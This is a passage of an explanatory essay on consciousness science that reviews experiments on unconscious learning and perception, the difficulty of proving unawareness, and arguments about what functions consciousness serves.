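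Critics had argued that earlier reports of unconscious conditioning didn't replicate, came from something other than the pairings, or relied on poor tests of awareness. Jan De Houwer, who had been one of the sceptics, agreed to become a co-author only if the effect appeared in his own laboratory in Ghent, which it did, with 32 people. To make sure the pairings caused the effect, the experimenters used strings that shared no letters with the words that followed them, and in most experiments they varied which string went with which category.

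To test awareness, Greenwald and De Houwer asked participants at the end to identify the strings under the same viewing conditions. They then estimated how much someone who scored zero on this test would have learned. Such estimates can be misleading, because a person who saw some of the strings might score zero by bad luck. The researchers simulated ten data sets in which people who saw nothing learned nothing, and eight still gave a significant result. A statistical correction for unreliable scores removed all eight false results, but the seven effects in the real data that they could correct this way remained significant.

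Two other findings suggest that the learning was not conscious. The few people who could see the strings learned no more than everyone else. And in one experiment, the experimenters paused to show the strings clearly for 20 trials and taught some people the reverse of the rule they had been exposed to. Nearly all of them learned the reversed rule, but learning it made no difference to how they responded afterwards.

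Greenwald and De Houwer then made the strings easy to see and started them 375 milliseconds before the word instead of 75. This time, people learned only if they could report which string went with which category. For those who didn't know the rule, the results from the first block of test trials favoured no learning by 21 to 1. Greenwald and De Houwer suggest that the brain automatically binds together events that are very close in time, but that people have to notice the connection across a longer gap. That could explain why people learned from strings they couldn't see but not from visible strings whose pattern they had missed. But Greenwald and De Houwer changed the visibility and the timing together, so the contrast alone doesn't show which one mattered.

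These experiments don't show that people acquired unconscious likes or dislikes, because nobody rated the strings. Participants may instead have learned to associate a string with the left or right key, and Greenwald and De Houwer acknowledge that they can't tell which they learned. They also cite a 2016 paper, co-written by De Houwer, on failed attempts to change what people like through hidden approach and avoidance training. The rankings in the 2008 gambling game did measure liking, but that experiment's main result has not held up.

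### Why might hidden letters work when hidden symbols fail?

Both the reward experiments and the successful letter experiments hid the stimulus, so hiding it can't explain why the results differed, but the task may. In the letter experiments, participants chose a key based on a visible word, and the hidden letters only had to change their accuracy slightly. In the reward experiments, only the hidden symbol indicated whether to act. The outcome also came much later, except in the flash suppression experiment, and people had to connect it with both the symbol and their own choice.

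The two sets of results may also conflict less than they seem to. In the 2024 experiment, the 95% confidence interval for learning with masked symbols runs from about −0.11 to 0.17. That excludes the d′ of 0.7 suggested by the gambling game, but not a d′ of 0.12, like those in the letter experiments. The tasks are too different to compare exactly, but people may learn from hidden rewards too, just too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

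The claim that people can't learn anything without awareness seems too strong, given Greenwald and De Houwer's careful tests. The evidence better fits the narrower claim that people must consciously perceive a cue to learn from it which action will be rewarded, or to remember this from earlier training, at least well enough to noticeably affect their choices.

People who can see the stimuli may not need to know the rule to learn from rewards. Höhmann and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which participants saw the stimuli and learned without being explicitly aware of what predicted the rewards. They also cite two patients with severe memory loss who learned which response went with which stimulus but could not describe the task. Like the amnesic patients in the eyeblink experiments, though, these two may have forgotten the rule.

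To test whether having to choose an action makes the difference, an experiment could keep Greenwald and De Houwer's 75-millisecond interval but remove the word, so that only the hidden letters indicated which key would earn money.

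## How can an experiment show that someone was unaware?

To claim that people learned something without awareness, an experimenter has to show that a hidden picture or an unnoticed rule affected their behavior and that they were unaware of it. Their unawareness is much harder to show, because the experimenter has to show that something was absent.

In an experiment by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues, a number word flashed between strings of random letters that masked it. A visible number followed, and people had to say quickly whether it was greater or smaller than five. They answered faster when the hidden number was on the same side of five as the visible one, so the meaning of the hidden number must have had some effect. But this is evidence of unconscious processing only if people didn't see the hidden number.

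### Asking people what they saw

The simplest method is to ask people after each trial whether they saw a number, but people differ in how much they have to see before they say yes. Two people might have the same faint impression of a shape, and the more cautious one might say she saw nothing while the other reports it. Psychologists call this threshold a criterion. If it is strict, the experimenter will miss some awareness and credit its effects to unconscious processing. A lenient criterion leads the experimenter to count some trials as conscious when the person saw nothing. It helps to add some trials with no hidden number, which show how often each person says yes anyway.

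In *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025), 32 researchers with differing views about consciousness tried to agree on good practice. Most (78%) preferred a four-point scale from "no experience" through "brief glimpse" and "almost clear" to "clear". Most (85%) also thought that trials rated "brief glimpse" should not count as unaware, since the person did see something. A minority replied that someone who glimpsed a flicker but has no idea which number it was is unaware of the number, which is what matters. How to classify these trials depends a lot on whether the experimenter told people that "brief glimpse" means seeing something they can't identify or seeing the number vaguely.

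Other experimenters ask people how confident they are. In the 1880s, Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow pressed two slightly different weights on people's fingers and asked which was heavier. People also rated their confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant that answering at all seemed nonsensical. Even when they gave a 0, they were right more often than chance.

But confidence isn't the same as awareness. You can see a distant sign as a blur and have no confidence about what it says, so you can give a low rating despite having had an experience. You can also feel sure of a hunch without having seen anything, and your high rating would then be mistaken for a sign of awareness.

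### Making people choose

In a forced-choice test, people answer a question about the stimulus, guessing if necessary, instead of judging their own experience. In the number experiment, they would have to say whether the hidden number was above or below five. If they are right only half the time, the experimenter concludes that they didn't see the number.

Such a test can miss awareness in several ways. The question might be too hard. Someone who glimpsed only the eyes in a hidden photograph might not be able to say whether the face was a man's or a woman's, but the eyes could still have affected her responses. A participant might also be bored or tired, especially if the test comes at the end of a long session. In the number experiment, she might confuse the hidden number with the visible one. If she glimpsed a 2 and then clearly saw a 6, she could easily answer "above five" when asked about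 the hidden number.

A forced-choice test can also overestimate awareness, because unconscious information might steer the guesses. Blindsight patients, for example, guess well about things they deny seeing. Micher, Mazenko and Lamy (2024) conclude in *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception* that healthy people's forced-choice answers can also draw on unconscious processing. A hidden stimulus that people rated as invisible influenced only their fast responses, whereas a stimulus they had seen influenced slow responses too. This difference suggests that the invisible ratings were not simply cautious descriptions of weak experiences.

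When reports and forced choices disagree, it isn't obvious which to believe. In another early experiment, Boris Sidis put cards so far away that people saw only a blurred spot, yet they named the letter or digit on the card much more often than expected by chance. They insisted they were just guessing. They may have picked up the shape unconsciously, or consciously seen enough of the blur to guess from it. Stockart and colleagues say there is currently no definitive way to decide between such explanations.

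As in the eyeblink experiments, people who fill in a questionnaire after the session may have forgotten the rule by then, or may just guess that there was one. They may also have known something useful that the questions didn't cover, or may work out the rule from the questions while answering.

### Why short tests miss awareness

Suppose a participant is asked on each of 20 trials whether a hidden number was above or below five. If she is guessing, she will get 10 right on average, with a 5.8% chance of getting at least 14 right and a 2.1% chance of getting at least 15. The usual standard accepts a 5% risk of mistaking luck for ability, so the experimenter needs at least 15 correct answers to reject the hypothesis that she was guessing.

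Now suppose that she does see a little, and her true accuracy is 60%. She will get 12 right on average, but will reach 15 only about 13% of the time. The other 87% of the time, the experimenter will probably label her unaware. Longer tests are much better at detecting the same ability:

| Trials | Correct answers needed | Chance that someone with 60% accuracy gets that many |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 13% |
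| 50 | 32 | 34% |
| 100 | 59 | 62% |
| 200 | 113 | 86% |

It is a mistake to treat a lack of evidence for awareness as evidence that there was none. If the participant gets 12 out of 20 right, the 95% confidence interval for her true accuracy runs from about 36% to 81%. That range is consistent with guessing, but also with seeing the number quite often.

Experimenters can combine scores from different people, which helps if they test enough of them, but studies in one large area of research usually tested too few.

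### Finding a T among Ls

In a contextual cueing experiment, people search for a sideways T among scattered Ls and press a key to show which way it points. About half of the arrangements repeat many times, always with the T in the same place, and the rest are new each time. Nobody tells the participants that some arrangements repeat. They get faster at finding the T in all the arrangements, but they improve more on the repeated ones, so they must have learned something about them.

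Afterwards, experimenters usually mix the repeated arrangements with new ones and ask people which they have seen before. Or they replace the T with another L and ask where the T would have been. When people do no better than chance, experimenters have typically concluded that the learning was unconscious. (The question here is awareness of a rule, since people can see the letters perfectly well.)

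In *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015) collected 73 of these studies, which reported 181 analyses of awareness tests. People did significantly better than chance in 21.5% of the analyses. The nonsignificant results in the other 78.5% seem to support unconscious learning, but luck alone should have produced significant results in 5% at most.

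Ninety-six of the analyses gave enough detail to calculate an effect size. On average, people beat chance by 0.31 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.37). When Vadillo and colleagues left out every analysis that was significant by itself, the average was still 0.16 (0.10 to 0.22), so there was some awareness even in the experiments that had apparently found none.

The median number of participants was 16. With a true effect of 0.31, an experiment that small would get a significant result about 21% of the time, almost exactly the rate observed. An experiment would need 84 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect with the usual two-sided test.

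Tests with more trials were more likely to find awareness, which suggests that the significant results weren't just due to journals preferring to publish them. If they were, they should have been most common in the shortest tests, where luck matters most. A different bias may have made the estimate of 0.31 too high, because experimenters who found no significant awareness often didn't report the numbers needed to include their results.

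Vadillo and colleagues argue that such slight awareness might still explain the learning, even though the effect on search times is usually larger than one standard deviation. They point out that search times come from hundreds of trials, while the awareness tests rarely had more than 24 or 40. When they simulated people who recognised two of the 12 repeated arrangements and guessed about the others, these people beat chance by only 0.44 standard deviations.

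This is a convincing argument that the original experiments hadn't shown an absence of awareness. Vadillo and colleagues also say that the learning was conscious, which is less certain. Someone might recognise two arrangements and still get faster at others she doesn't recognise, and a vague, unconscious familiarity might help her guess correctly in the recognition test. Most of the 96 results, taken individually, were also somewhat more likely if there was no awareness, though none favoured that conclusion strongly. A later experiment, *Global Repetition Influences Contextual Cueing*, pooled the answers of 83 people, who said they recognised 58.4% of the old arrangements and 50.3% of the new ones, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.08).

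### Picking out the unaware people

If a group turns out to be slightly aware, analysing only the people who showed no awareness works less well than one might expect.

Suppose 100 people take the 20-trial test, and all of them have a true accuracy of 60%. About 24 of them will get 10 or fewer right by bad luck. These 24 will average about 9, so they will look completely unaware. But if they take the test again, they will average about 12, because they were never less aware than the others. Finding that they learned something is therefore not evidence of unconscious learning.

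This is an example of regression to the mean, which means that people who are extreme on one measure tend to be less extreme on another. The size of the effect depends on the correlation between the measures. If we express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the group average, then

expected learning score = correlation × awareness score.

If the correlation between awareness and learning is 0.3, people one standard deviation below average in awareness should be only 0.3 standard deviations below average in learning. As long as the group as a whole learned a lot, the "unaware" people will have learned a fair amount too.

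Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, simulated 200 people whose learning and awareness both came from the same knowledge, with random error added to each. By design, nobody could learn anything unconsciously. Learning made people 101 milliseconds faster on average, and those who scored zero or below for awareness were still 64 milliseconds faster.

He then checked this with real people. In a contextual cueing experiment he had run with Andrea Smyth, 40 participants had to say which quarter of the screen would have held the missing T. Fourteen of them scored no better than chance (25%) in the first half of this test, although they had been 116 milliseconds faster on repeated arrangements. If they were unaware, they should have stayed at chance in the second half, but nine improved and only two got worse. Their average accuracy rose by 8 percentage points and was no longer at chance.

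Shanks also applied the argument to the claim that people can do arithmetic unconsciously. Sklar and colleagues had used flashing patterns to hide sums such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" from 42 people, who then read a visible digit aloud. People read the digit faster when it was the answer to the hidden sum. But when asked whether the sum's first digit was odd or even, they were right 65% of the time on average, so many of them could evidently see some of the sum. Sklar and colleagues excluded 25 people who seemed aware and found the effect in the remaining 17, but ten of those 17 had still scored above chance. Shanks then simulated people whose arithmetic effect depended entirely on what they had seen. Excluding the "aware" ones still left an effect of about 11 milliseconds. The real effect was 15 milliseconds, with a confidence interval from about 7 to 23.

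None of this proves that the selected people were aware. Shanks accepts that the same pattern would appear if some of them had learned unconsciously. He argues that selecting people this way produces apparent unconscious learning whether or not there is any. In his own experiment, the apparently unaware people had learned slightly more than the group average of 81 milliseconds, whereas his account predicts slightly less. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

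An unreliable awareness test can also make awareness seem irrelevant to learning. If an experimenter classified people by tossing a coin, the "unaware" half would learn just as much as the "aware" half. So a low correlation between awareness and learning, which people often cite as evidence that the learning was unconscious, may only mean that the test was poor. Shanks raises this possibility about Clark and Squire's delay conditioning results, but admits it doesn't explain why the same kind of questionnaire predicted trace conditioning so well.

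Selecting trials rather than people causes the same problem. Suppose a hidden number speeds people up by 100 milliseconds when they see it and has no effect when they don't. If people did see the number on a tenth of the trials they reported as "unseen", the "unseen" trials will show an average speed-up of 10 milliseconds. These mistakes create false evidence for unconscious processing, so they can't explain why the later experiments with masked rewards found no evidence of it.

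### When the stimulus is too weak

Experimenters can also make a picture too faint. Like the masked reward symbols, a picture faint enough that nobody notices it may also be too weak for the brain to register, in which case we learn little from a negative result.

Eriksson, Fontan and Pedale (2020), in *Make the Unconscious Explicit to Boost the Science of Consciousness*, recommend including an easier task as a benchmark. They discuss an experiment that found no difference in brain activity when hidden faces had neutral or emotional expressions. This could mean that the brain can't process expressions unconsciously, or that it didn't register the hidden images as faces at all. The experiment couldn't rule out the second explanation because it didn't compare the faces with, say, scrambled ones. If the brain had responded differently to faces and scrambled faces but not to different expressions,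 the result would have been much stronger evidence that it can't process expressions unconsciously.

They also want experimenters to show that their method can detect the process when it is conscious. In one study, people had to remember where a faint square had appeared and then mentally rotate its position. The researchers found no brain activity that accompanied the rotation of squares people hadn't seen. But they also found no difference in brain activity during the rotation between trials where people had seen the square and trials with no square. As Eriksson and colleagues point out, a method that can't detect conscious rotation can't show that unconscious rotation doesn't happen.

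Strict rules about awareness cause a similar problem. If unconscious processing can help people guess, an experimenter who excludes everyone who guesses above chance may be excluding the best examples of it. If "unaware" means seeing nothing at all, the experimenter will also discard trials on which people noticed a flicker but had no idea what it was.

### Do opposite effects cancel out?

An experiment can also miss unconscious processing if it affects people in opposite directions. Suppose a hidden number speeds half the participants up by 15 milliseconds and slows the other half down by 15. The average effect is zero, so the usual analysis finds nothing, although the number affected everybody. This is plausible because hidden stimuli sometimes slow people down when one would expect them to help, depending on the timing.

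Yaron, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing*, looked for such cases in 26 negative results from eight studies, using two tests they designed. The first randomly splits each person's trials into two halves, 500 times, and checks how often the effect goes in the same direction in both. If a hidden number reliably slows someone down, the directions will usually match, even if the number speeds up other people. If there is only noise, they will match about half the time. The second test measures the size of each person's effect, ignoring its direction. For both tests, they shuffled the labels on the trials to find out what chance alone would produce.

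Each test found two significant effects among the 26. Together they found three different effects, none of which remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Two of the three came from experiments by Skora and colleagues, and a reanalysis of those experiments suggested that people had been partly aware of the stimuli. Three older statistical methods, which also look for effects in individuals, found no significant effects.

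To check whether the tests were bad at finding hidden effects, Yaron and colleagues ran them on 136 negative results from other areas of psychology. The two tests found effects in 62% and 69% of these. However, 121 of the 136 results concerned people's confidence in their answers, where opposite habits are easy to imagine. For example, one person might feel surer when she presses the left key and another when she presses the right. The 15 results from other kinds of experiment are a fairer comparison. The tests found effects in five and six of them, which still suggests that the tests can work.

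Yaron and colleagues admit that experiments of the usual size give their tests little power to detect small effects. But they calculate that if even an eighth of the data sets had contained a hidden effect, they should have found more than they did. The eight studies also weren't a systematic sample. Still, opposite effects now seem unlikely to explain most of the failures to find unconscious processing. The results don't rule out that the stimuli were too weak, because a stimulus that the brain never registered wouldn't affect anyone in either direction.

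### What a convincing design needs

In a better version of the number experiment, the experimenter would first adjust the display for each person until she can't see the number, so that few people or trials have to be discarded later. The experimenter would then ask her both what she saw and whether the number was above or below five, since that is the feature that is supposed to affect her. Stockart and colleagues recommend asking both questions on every trial when possible, because awareness can vary from one trial to the next. But she would then have three things to do on each trial, which might weaken the effect the experimenter is looking for.

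The awareness test also has to be long enough. In 12 studies that Stockart and colleagues mention, the median was about 77 trials for the awareness test and 213 for the effect itself. Ideally, experimenters would plan to keep testing until the results clearly favoured either awareness or its absence. If they still had to exclude people, they could follow Shanks's advice and exclude them by their scores on the odd-numbered awareness trials, then use the even-numbered trials to check that the rest are at chance. As an easy benchmark, they could test whether a hidden 4 speeds up the response to a visible 4, which would show that the brain registered the hidden numbers.

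Even then, a significant effect on speed and a non-significant awareness test wouldn't show that speed revealed more than the awareness test did. *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging*, a reanalysis of 16 brain-scanning studies, calls it a fallacy to assume so without comparing the two directly. An experimenter could use each response time to guess which side of five the hidden number was on, then check whether these guesses were more accurate than the participant's own. Stockart and colleagues cite several studies that compared measures this way and found no difference. That may be because the effects were conscious, or because turning response times into right-or-wrong guesses loses information.

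Some researchers avoid having to prove that awareness was zero. With certain kinds of mask, a longer gap between the hidden stimulus and the mask makes the stimulus harder to see but increases its effect on responses. If the effect came only from what people saw, the effect should shrink as the stimulus gets harder to see. So far this approach has worked mainly with simple stimuli, and critics argue that a single process can sometimes produce the same pattern.

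The philosopher Ian Phillips doubts that any of these improvements will bring agreement. In *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, a reply to Stockart and colleagues, he argues that even if everyone followed their advice, some participants would still deny seeing a stimulus and guess correctly about it. One camp of researchers would say that these participants perceived it unconsciously, and the other that they had a weak experience and a strict criterion for reporting it. More trials would measure the guessing more precisely but wouldn't show which camp is right.

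Phillips is right about those cases, but many experiments need not depend on them. If people report seeing nothing and also do no better than chance on a long forced-choice test, both camps can agree that those people were unaware. The main objections would then come from those who, like Block, think we can experience things we have no access to, and neither kind of test could rule that out.

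## If a task can be done without awareness, is it ruled out as a function?

Suppose an experimenter has dealt with all these difficulties and shown that people can use a word they did not see. Many researchers would conclude that using words in that way is not a function of consciousness. They assume that if a task is a function of consciousness, people cannot do it without consciousness. One clear success without awareness is enough to refute that necessity claim.

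Researchers have reported that people can learn, reason, pursue goals and control their responses without awareness. If these reports are right, and if consciousness has a function only in tasks that people can't do without it, then it may have few functions.

### Can unconscious processes do everything?

The psychologist Ran Hassin argued in *Yes It Can* (2013) that unconscious processes can perform the same fundamental, high-level functions as conscious ones. By "fundamental" he meant the basic operations that make up a complicated task. To find out whether people can do a task unconsciously, he recommended breaking it into these operations and testing them under conditions that let them happen without awareness.

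Hassin had two general reasons for expecting important mental functions to work without consciousness. People can deal with very little consciously at any one time, so it would be surprising if everything important had to be conscious. And on some theories, consciousness as we know it appeared late in evolution, so earlier minds must have managed without it. Neither reason is strong, because a process that handles little at a time can still be indispensable, and consciousness may have brought new abilities when it appeared.

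Most of his case came from experiments. In one line of research, people seemed to make complicated decisions better after a period of "unconscious thought". In another, a single glimpse of the American flag seemed to shift people's political attitudes for up to eight months.

Hesselmann and Moors (2015), in *Definitely maybe*, complained that Hassin hadn't cited any conflicting evidence. Other researchers had failed to confirm the predictions of unconscious thought theory, and a large multi-laboratory project had failed to reproduce the flag effect. Participants in the flag experiments may not have realised that the flag influenced them, but they could see it, so the experiments couldn't show what people can do without awareness of the stimulus.

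Hesselmann and Moors were also sceptical about continuous flash suppression, the method behind the claim that people can do sums they aren't aware of seeing. Brain scans suggest that the flashing patterns greatly reduce the response to the hidden picture early in visual processing. If only a loose collection of simple features gets through, the brain has little to read or add up. This makes the positive reports surprising, but it also makes failures with this method weaker evidence about what unconscious processes can do.

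Goldstein and Hassin (2017), in a commentary on that paper, accepted that the original review had been selective, but replied that it had also left out a lot of favourable evidence and that the criticisms concerned only a small part of what it covered. They also defended experiments with visible stimuli, because people do many things unconsciously with stimuli they can see. That is a good reason to run such experiments, but finding out what conscious perception contributes still requires experiments that remove it.

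More importantly, Goldstein and Hassin argue that when people fail at a task without awareness, the lack of awareness may not be the cause. For years, experimenters could hide a picture only by showing it very briefly, so some of the apparent limits of unconscious processing may have been due to the short exposure. They conclude that it is a mistake to look for the one function that only consciousness can perform.

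Hassin's claim covers every fundamental function, and the evidence is far too limited to establish that. The failures to learn from hidden rewards count against the claim, unless the symbols were too faint to affect people at all. The strongest evidence against it would be a task that people fail even though the hidden stimulus clearly affects them.

### Doing the opposite

The psychologist Larry Jacoby developed a method that can produce such a challenge. Suppose the word "table" flashes up briefly, and you then have to complete "tab__" with any word except the one that flashed. If you saw "table", you can avoid it and write "tablet". If you didn't see it but it still affected you, it may be the first word that comes to mind, and you have no reason to reject it. In this task, called an exclusion task, an unconscious influence shows up as a mistake.

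*Blindsight is unlike normal conscious vision* (2008) describes an exclusion task with the blindsight patient GY. On each trial, a pattern of stripes appeared in the upper or lower part of his visual field, and he had to report the opposite location. He could do this in his normal field, but in his blind field he tended to report the stripes' real location, and he made more mistakes when their contrast was higher.

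This is hard to explain by saying that the stripes were too faint. A stronger signal should normally make an instruction easier to follow, but here it made GY's performance worse. Information about the location was evidently affecting his answers, but he couldn't apply the instruction to it.

*The nature of blindsight*, a later discussion, describes GY's performance on this task as no better than chance, whereas the original report describes a bias towards the real location. A bias is much better evidence of an influence that he couldn't control, because random answers would be consistent with the stripes having had no effect.

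Some researchers think that blindsight is just very poor conscious vision. If so, GY may have been dimly aware of the stripes. *The nature of blindsight* mentions a finding that counts against this. Patients are better at choosing between two alternatives than at saying whether anything was there, even after correcting for how cautious they are about saying yes. They seem to have information that they can use to choose between alternatives but not to tell whether something was there.

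GY's result is good evidence that unconscious information can be strong enough to guide a response but unavailable for following an unusual instruction. But he was one man with brain damage, and his sighted field differed from his blind field in more than awareness. A fairer comparison would use faint stripes in the sighted field and strong ones in the blind field, chosen so that he could locate both equally well under the ordinary instruction. If he could then reverse his answers only for the stripes he saw, signal strength would be a much less likely explanation for the difference.

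### Posting a card after a delay

DF, the patient who could post a card through a slot without being able to say how the slot was tilted, seemed to reveal another limit. She had brain damage from carbon monoxide poisoning, but she could also adjust her hand correctly when reaching for objects whose size and shape she couldn't judge. Schenk and Hesse (2017) describe the best-known explanation, that vision divides into two streams. The ventral stream leads to the temporal cortex and supports visual perception. The dorsal stream leads to the parietal cortex and guides actions. On this account, DF's ventral stream was damaged and her dorsal stream still worked.

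Under the same account, an action after a delay must rely on the ventral stream. DF had trouble with posting after a delay, which seemed to confirm this. Kanai and colleagues therefore used her case to argue that consciousness generates representations of things no longer in view.

But when an experimenter hides the slot and makes DF wait, she has to remember the slot and also prepare her movement without seeing it. Hesse and Schenk (2014), in *Delayed action does not always require the ventral stream*, gave her the posting task again and varied how much she could see. As the title indicates, they concluded that people can sometimes act after a delay without the ventral stream. If that is right, the delay alone can't explain why she had failed.

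DF is also a problematic example of someone with only one damaged stream. Hesse, Ball and Schenk (2014), in *Pointing in Visual Periphery*, asked her to point with each hand at targets at three distances to the left and right of where she was looking. She was much worse than normal in every condition. They concluded that her dorsal stream was damaged too, and that researchers need a new explanation for the actions she performs well. Her failures after a delay might then reflect damage to the system that guides actions, so they are weak evidence about what people need consciousness for.

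### Should Mary hire John?

Remiszewski, Łacny and colleagues (2026), in *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences*, looked for a limit in healthy people by making the same kind of decision progressively harder. They used the same masks throughout and changed only what people had to do with the hidden word. Earlier attempts had mostly compared experiments that hid their stimuli in different ways.

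Each of the 40 participants made 20 decisions of each kind. In a simple decision, they read that they would learn whether Edward was stupid or clever, and would then have to say whether a friend should hire him. The words "Edward is" then appeared, followed by a hidden "stupid" or "clever". In a medium decision, they read that Mary wanted to hire a physicist, and the hidden word gave John's profession as "physicist" or "accountant". In a complex decision, Mary wanted someone with a science degree, so they also had to work out that a physicist would have one.

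The hidden word appeared for about 32 milliseconds on average, with random strings of capital letters before and after it. Before the experiment, the researchers shortened this time for each participant until that person could no longer tell real words from invented ones.

| Decision | What people had to do with the hidden word | Correct | Bayes factor for differing from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
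| Simple | Use its meaning | 57.94% | 187 |
| Medium | Compare it with a word they had read | 54.19% | 8.4 |
| Complex | Work out whether it fitted a description | 52.31% | 0.44 |

The hidden word clearly influenced the simple decisions and probably influenced the medium ones. For the complex decisions, the results were about 2.3 times as likely if people were guessing as if the word had influenced them, which is inconclusive.

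Remiszewski and colleagues warn against concluding that unconscious processing stops where inference begins. People got an average of 10.8 out of 20 decisions right in the medium condition and 10.5 in the complex one. A direct comparison favoured no difference between the two (Bayes factor 0.28). The results also couldn't distinguish a gradual decline across the three conditions from a single drop after the simple one. Unconscious processing may reach a limit somewhere in the complex condition, but the experiment doesn't establish where.

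The three conditions also differed in ways that have little to do with inference. "Stupid" is an unpleasant word and might push people towards "no" even if they don't connect it to Edward. "Physicist" and "accountant" have no such obvious effect, which makes the medium condition more interesting. But people could do well there if the hidden word merely seemed familiar, because the right answer was "yes" whenever it repeated the word they had just read. "Science degree" is related to "physicist" but doesn't repeat it, so a weaker association could explain the lower score in the complex condition.

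A little awareness could also have contributed. On a final test, participants distinguished hidden words from invented ones 51.11% of the time. This result favours guessing, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 53%, and the effect in the medium condition was also small.

On occasional trials, the experimenters left the last word visible to check that people were paying attention, and people were right 94% of the time. So although people can make simple decisions using a word they haven't seen, they do it only slightly better than chance. It would be odd to conclude from this that seeing the word has no function in the decision.

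### What does one success refute?

People can walk around their own homes in the dark. They don't need sight to get to the kitchen, but it doesn't follow that sight has no function in getting around the house. With the lights on, they move faster and notice the bag that someone has left in the hall.

Shepherd and Bayne make three objections to inferring functions from what people can't do without consciousness. One is that something can contribute to a task without being necessary for it. Seeing someone's face helps us tell more quickly how she feels, although her voice may be enough. Some contributions are harmful, as when speaking aloud makes it harder to keep words in mind. Consciousness might likewise help with some tasks and interfere with others.

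Another objection is that consciousness might take part in a task usually, or only in special circumstances, but not every time. People who sometimes notice their own mistakes unconsciously may still notice them consciously most of the time. Shepherd and Bayne add that the nervous system often has more than one way of doing something, so researchers may find few parts that are strictly necessary.

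Their remaining objection applies when people really can't do a task without consciousness. They imagine a car that can reach 180 miles an hour. The car may need a working starter to get there, but the starter hardly explains how it goes so fast. The engine and the aerodynamics explain that. Similarly, consciousness might be necessary for a task but explain very little about how people do it. In that case, it would hardly have a causal-role function in the task.

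If people can do a task without awareness, then awareness isn't necessary for it, but awareness may still contribute when it is present. To show that it contributes nothing, an experimenter would need to find that people do the task just as well without awareness as with it, when the information they have is equally good in both cases.

Shepherd and Bayne propose asking instead what a specific aspect of consciousness, such as seeing a colour or feeling mental effort, does to a given capacity, such as recognising faces or switching between tasks. The aspect might enable the capacity, enhance it, inhibit it or do something else.

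People have argued for decades about whether consciousness is needed to start and control voluntary actions, often citing Libet's experiment. But voluntary actions involve perceiving, planning, remembering and moving, in combinations that depend on the action. Consciousness could be important for choosing a route but not for lifting a foot onto the bus, in which case a single answer for all voluntary actions would be misleading.

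### Upright and upside-down faces

Shepherd and Bayne apply their approach to experiments by Stein and Peelen, who wanted to separate functions that require consciousness from those that don't. Stein and Peelen showed participants faces for 8 to 33 milliseconds, each followed by a mask. Participants had to say which side of the screen the face was on, whether they had seen a face, and whether it was upright or upside down.

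When faces were shown for 8 milliseconds, participants could not tell upright ones from upside-down ones, but they were slightly better at detecting and locating the upright ones. Their brains must therefore have registered something about the faces' orientation. Stein and Peelen concluded that unconscious processes produce at least part of this advantage.

Shepherd and Bayne accept the result but think the longer displays deserve more attention. At 17 and 25 milliseconds, people could tell which way up the faces were, so consciousness may have played a part. The advantage for upright faces was larger at these middle durations than at 8 or 33 milliseconds. Shepherd and Bayne suggest that conscious and unconscious processes might work together in finding faces, and that researchers could explore this by changing which features of a face are visible.

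That would be worth doing, but the existing pattern may have a simpler explanation. A longer display makes awareness more likely, but it also gives the brain more information. At 8 milliseconds, there may be too little information for a large advantage. At 33 milliseconds, any face may be so easy to find that its orientation hardly matters. Goldstein and Hassin raised this problem about brief pictures, and asking what consciousness enhances doesn't remove it.

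In *Comparing Conscious and Unconscious Conflict Adaptation*, Desender, Van Lierde and Van den Bussche (2013) asked students to press one key for the number 1 and another for the number 9. A distracting 1 or 9 appeared before each target, always for 33 milliseconds. The students were slower when the distractor didn't match the target, but after one such conflict, the distractor on the next trial affected them less. Some theories say that this kind of adjustment requires consciousness, but earlier experiments had given contradictory results.

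The 56 students in the analysis adjusted to conflict both when a mask hid the distractor and when it didn't. After a conflict, the slowing fell from 109 to 83 milliseconds with visible distractors and from 20 to 8 milliseconds with hidden ones. If the masks worked, consciousness was not necessary for the adjustment.

Whether awareness enhanced the adjustment depends on how we measure it. The slowing fell by 26 milliseconds with visible distractors and 12 with hidden ones, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). But as a share of the original slowing, the reduction was about 24% with visible distractors and 60% with hidden ones. The visible distractors slowed people much more to begin with, so we can't tell from Desender and colleagues' results whether people who see a conflict adjust better or simply have more to adjust to.

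### Are necessity claims easier to test?

A defender of necessity claims could point out that such claims can at least be proved wrong. If someone says that people can't follow an exclusion instruction for a stimulus they don't see, one convincing demonstration that they can would refute her. If she says only that consciousness "modulates" exclusion, almost any result will fit. An improvement counts as enhancement, a decline counts as inhibition, and if nothing changes, she can say that consciousness matters in other circumstances.

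This advantage is real but smaller in practice than it sounds. Success at a task refutes a necessity claim only if people were unaware, and researchers often can't agree on whether they were. A failure, as with the hidden reward symbols, might mean only that the stimulus was too weak. Defenders of a necessity claim can therefore explain away unwelcome results too.

Claims about enhancement can also be made precise. A researcher could predict that when people locate seen and unseen stripes equally well, they will be at least 20 percentage points more accurate at reversing their answers for the seen ones. A difference of 2 points would refute that prediction. Shepherd and Bayne don't make such predictions because they aim to say how an account of function should be structured. Without them, however, their approach establishes only that the function of consciousness is complicated.

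Necessity claims are still useful for choosing which tasks to study. If people repeatedly fail at a task without awareness, even when the hidden stimulus strongly affects them, that task is a good starting point for asking what awareness contributes. GY's exclusion task meets that condition better than DF's delayed posting or the complex decisions about Mary and John.

### Many functions, one algorithm?

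In *The Functional Contributions of Consciousness* (2022), the philosopher Dylan Ludwig argues that consciousness does different things in different parts of mental life. In vision, it may help people combine information over longer periods and larger areas. In emotion, it may help them hold back a response, and in dealing with others, it may help them correct their prejudices. Ludwig calls this view functional pluralism. It implies that no single function has to be present in every experience, so someone could have a headache without combining information or correcting a prejudice.

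Ludwig requires each of these functions to be unique to consciousness, so that finding one in an animal or a machine would indicate experience. But if a function never occurs unconsciously, consciousness is necessary for it, so Ludwig's pluralism is a collection of necessity claims. A single case of a function being performed unconsciously can remove it from the list. Shepherd and Bayne can keep such a function because they don't require uniqueness, but they lose the simple test for consciousness in other creatures, since an animal might perform the same function unconsciously.

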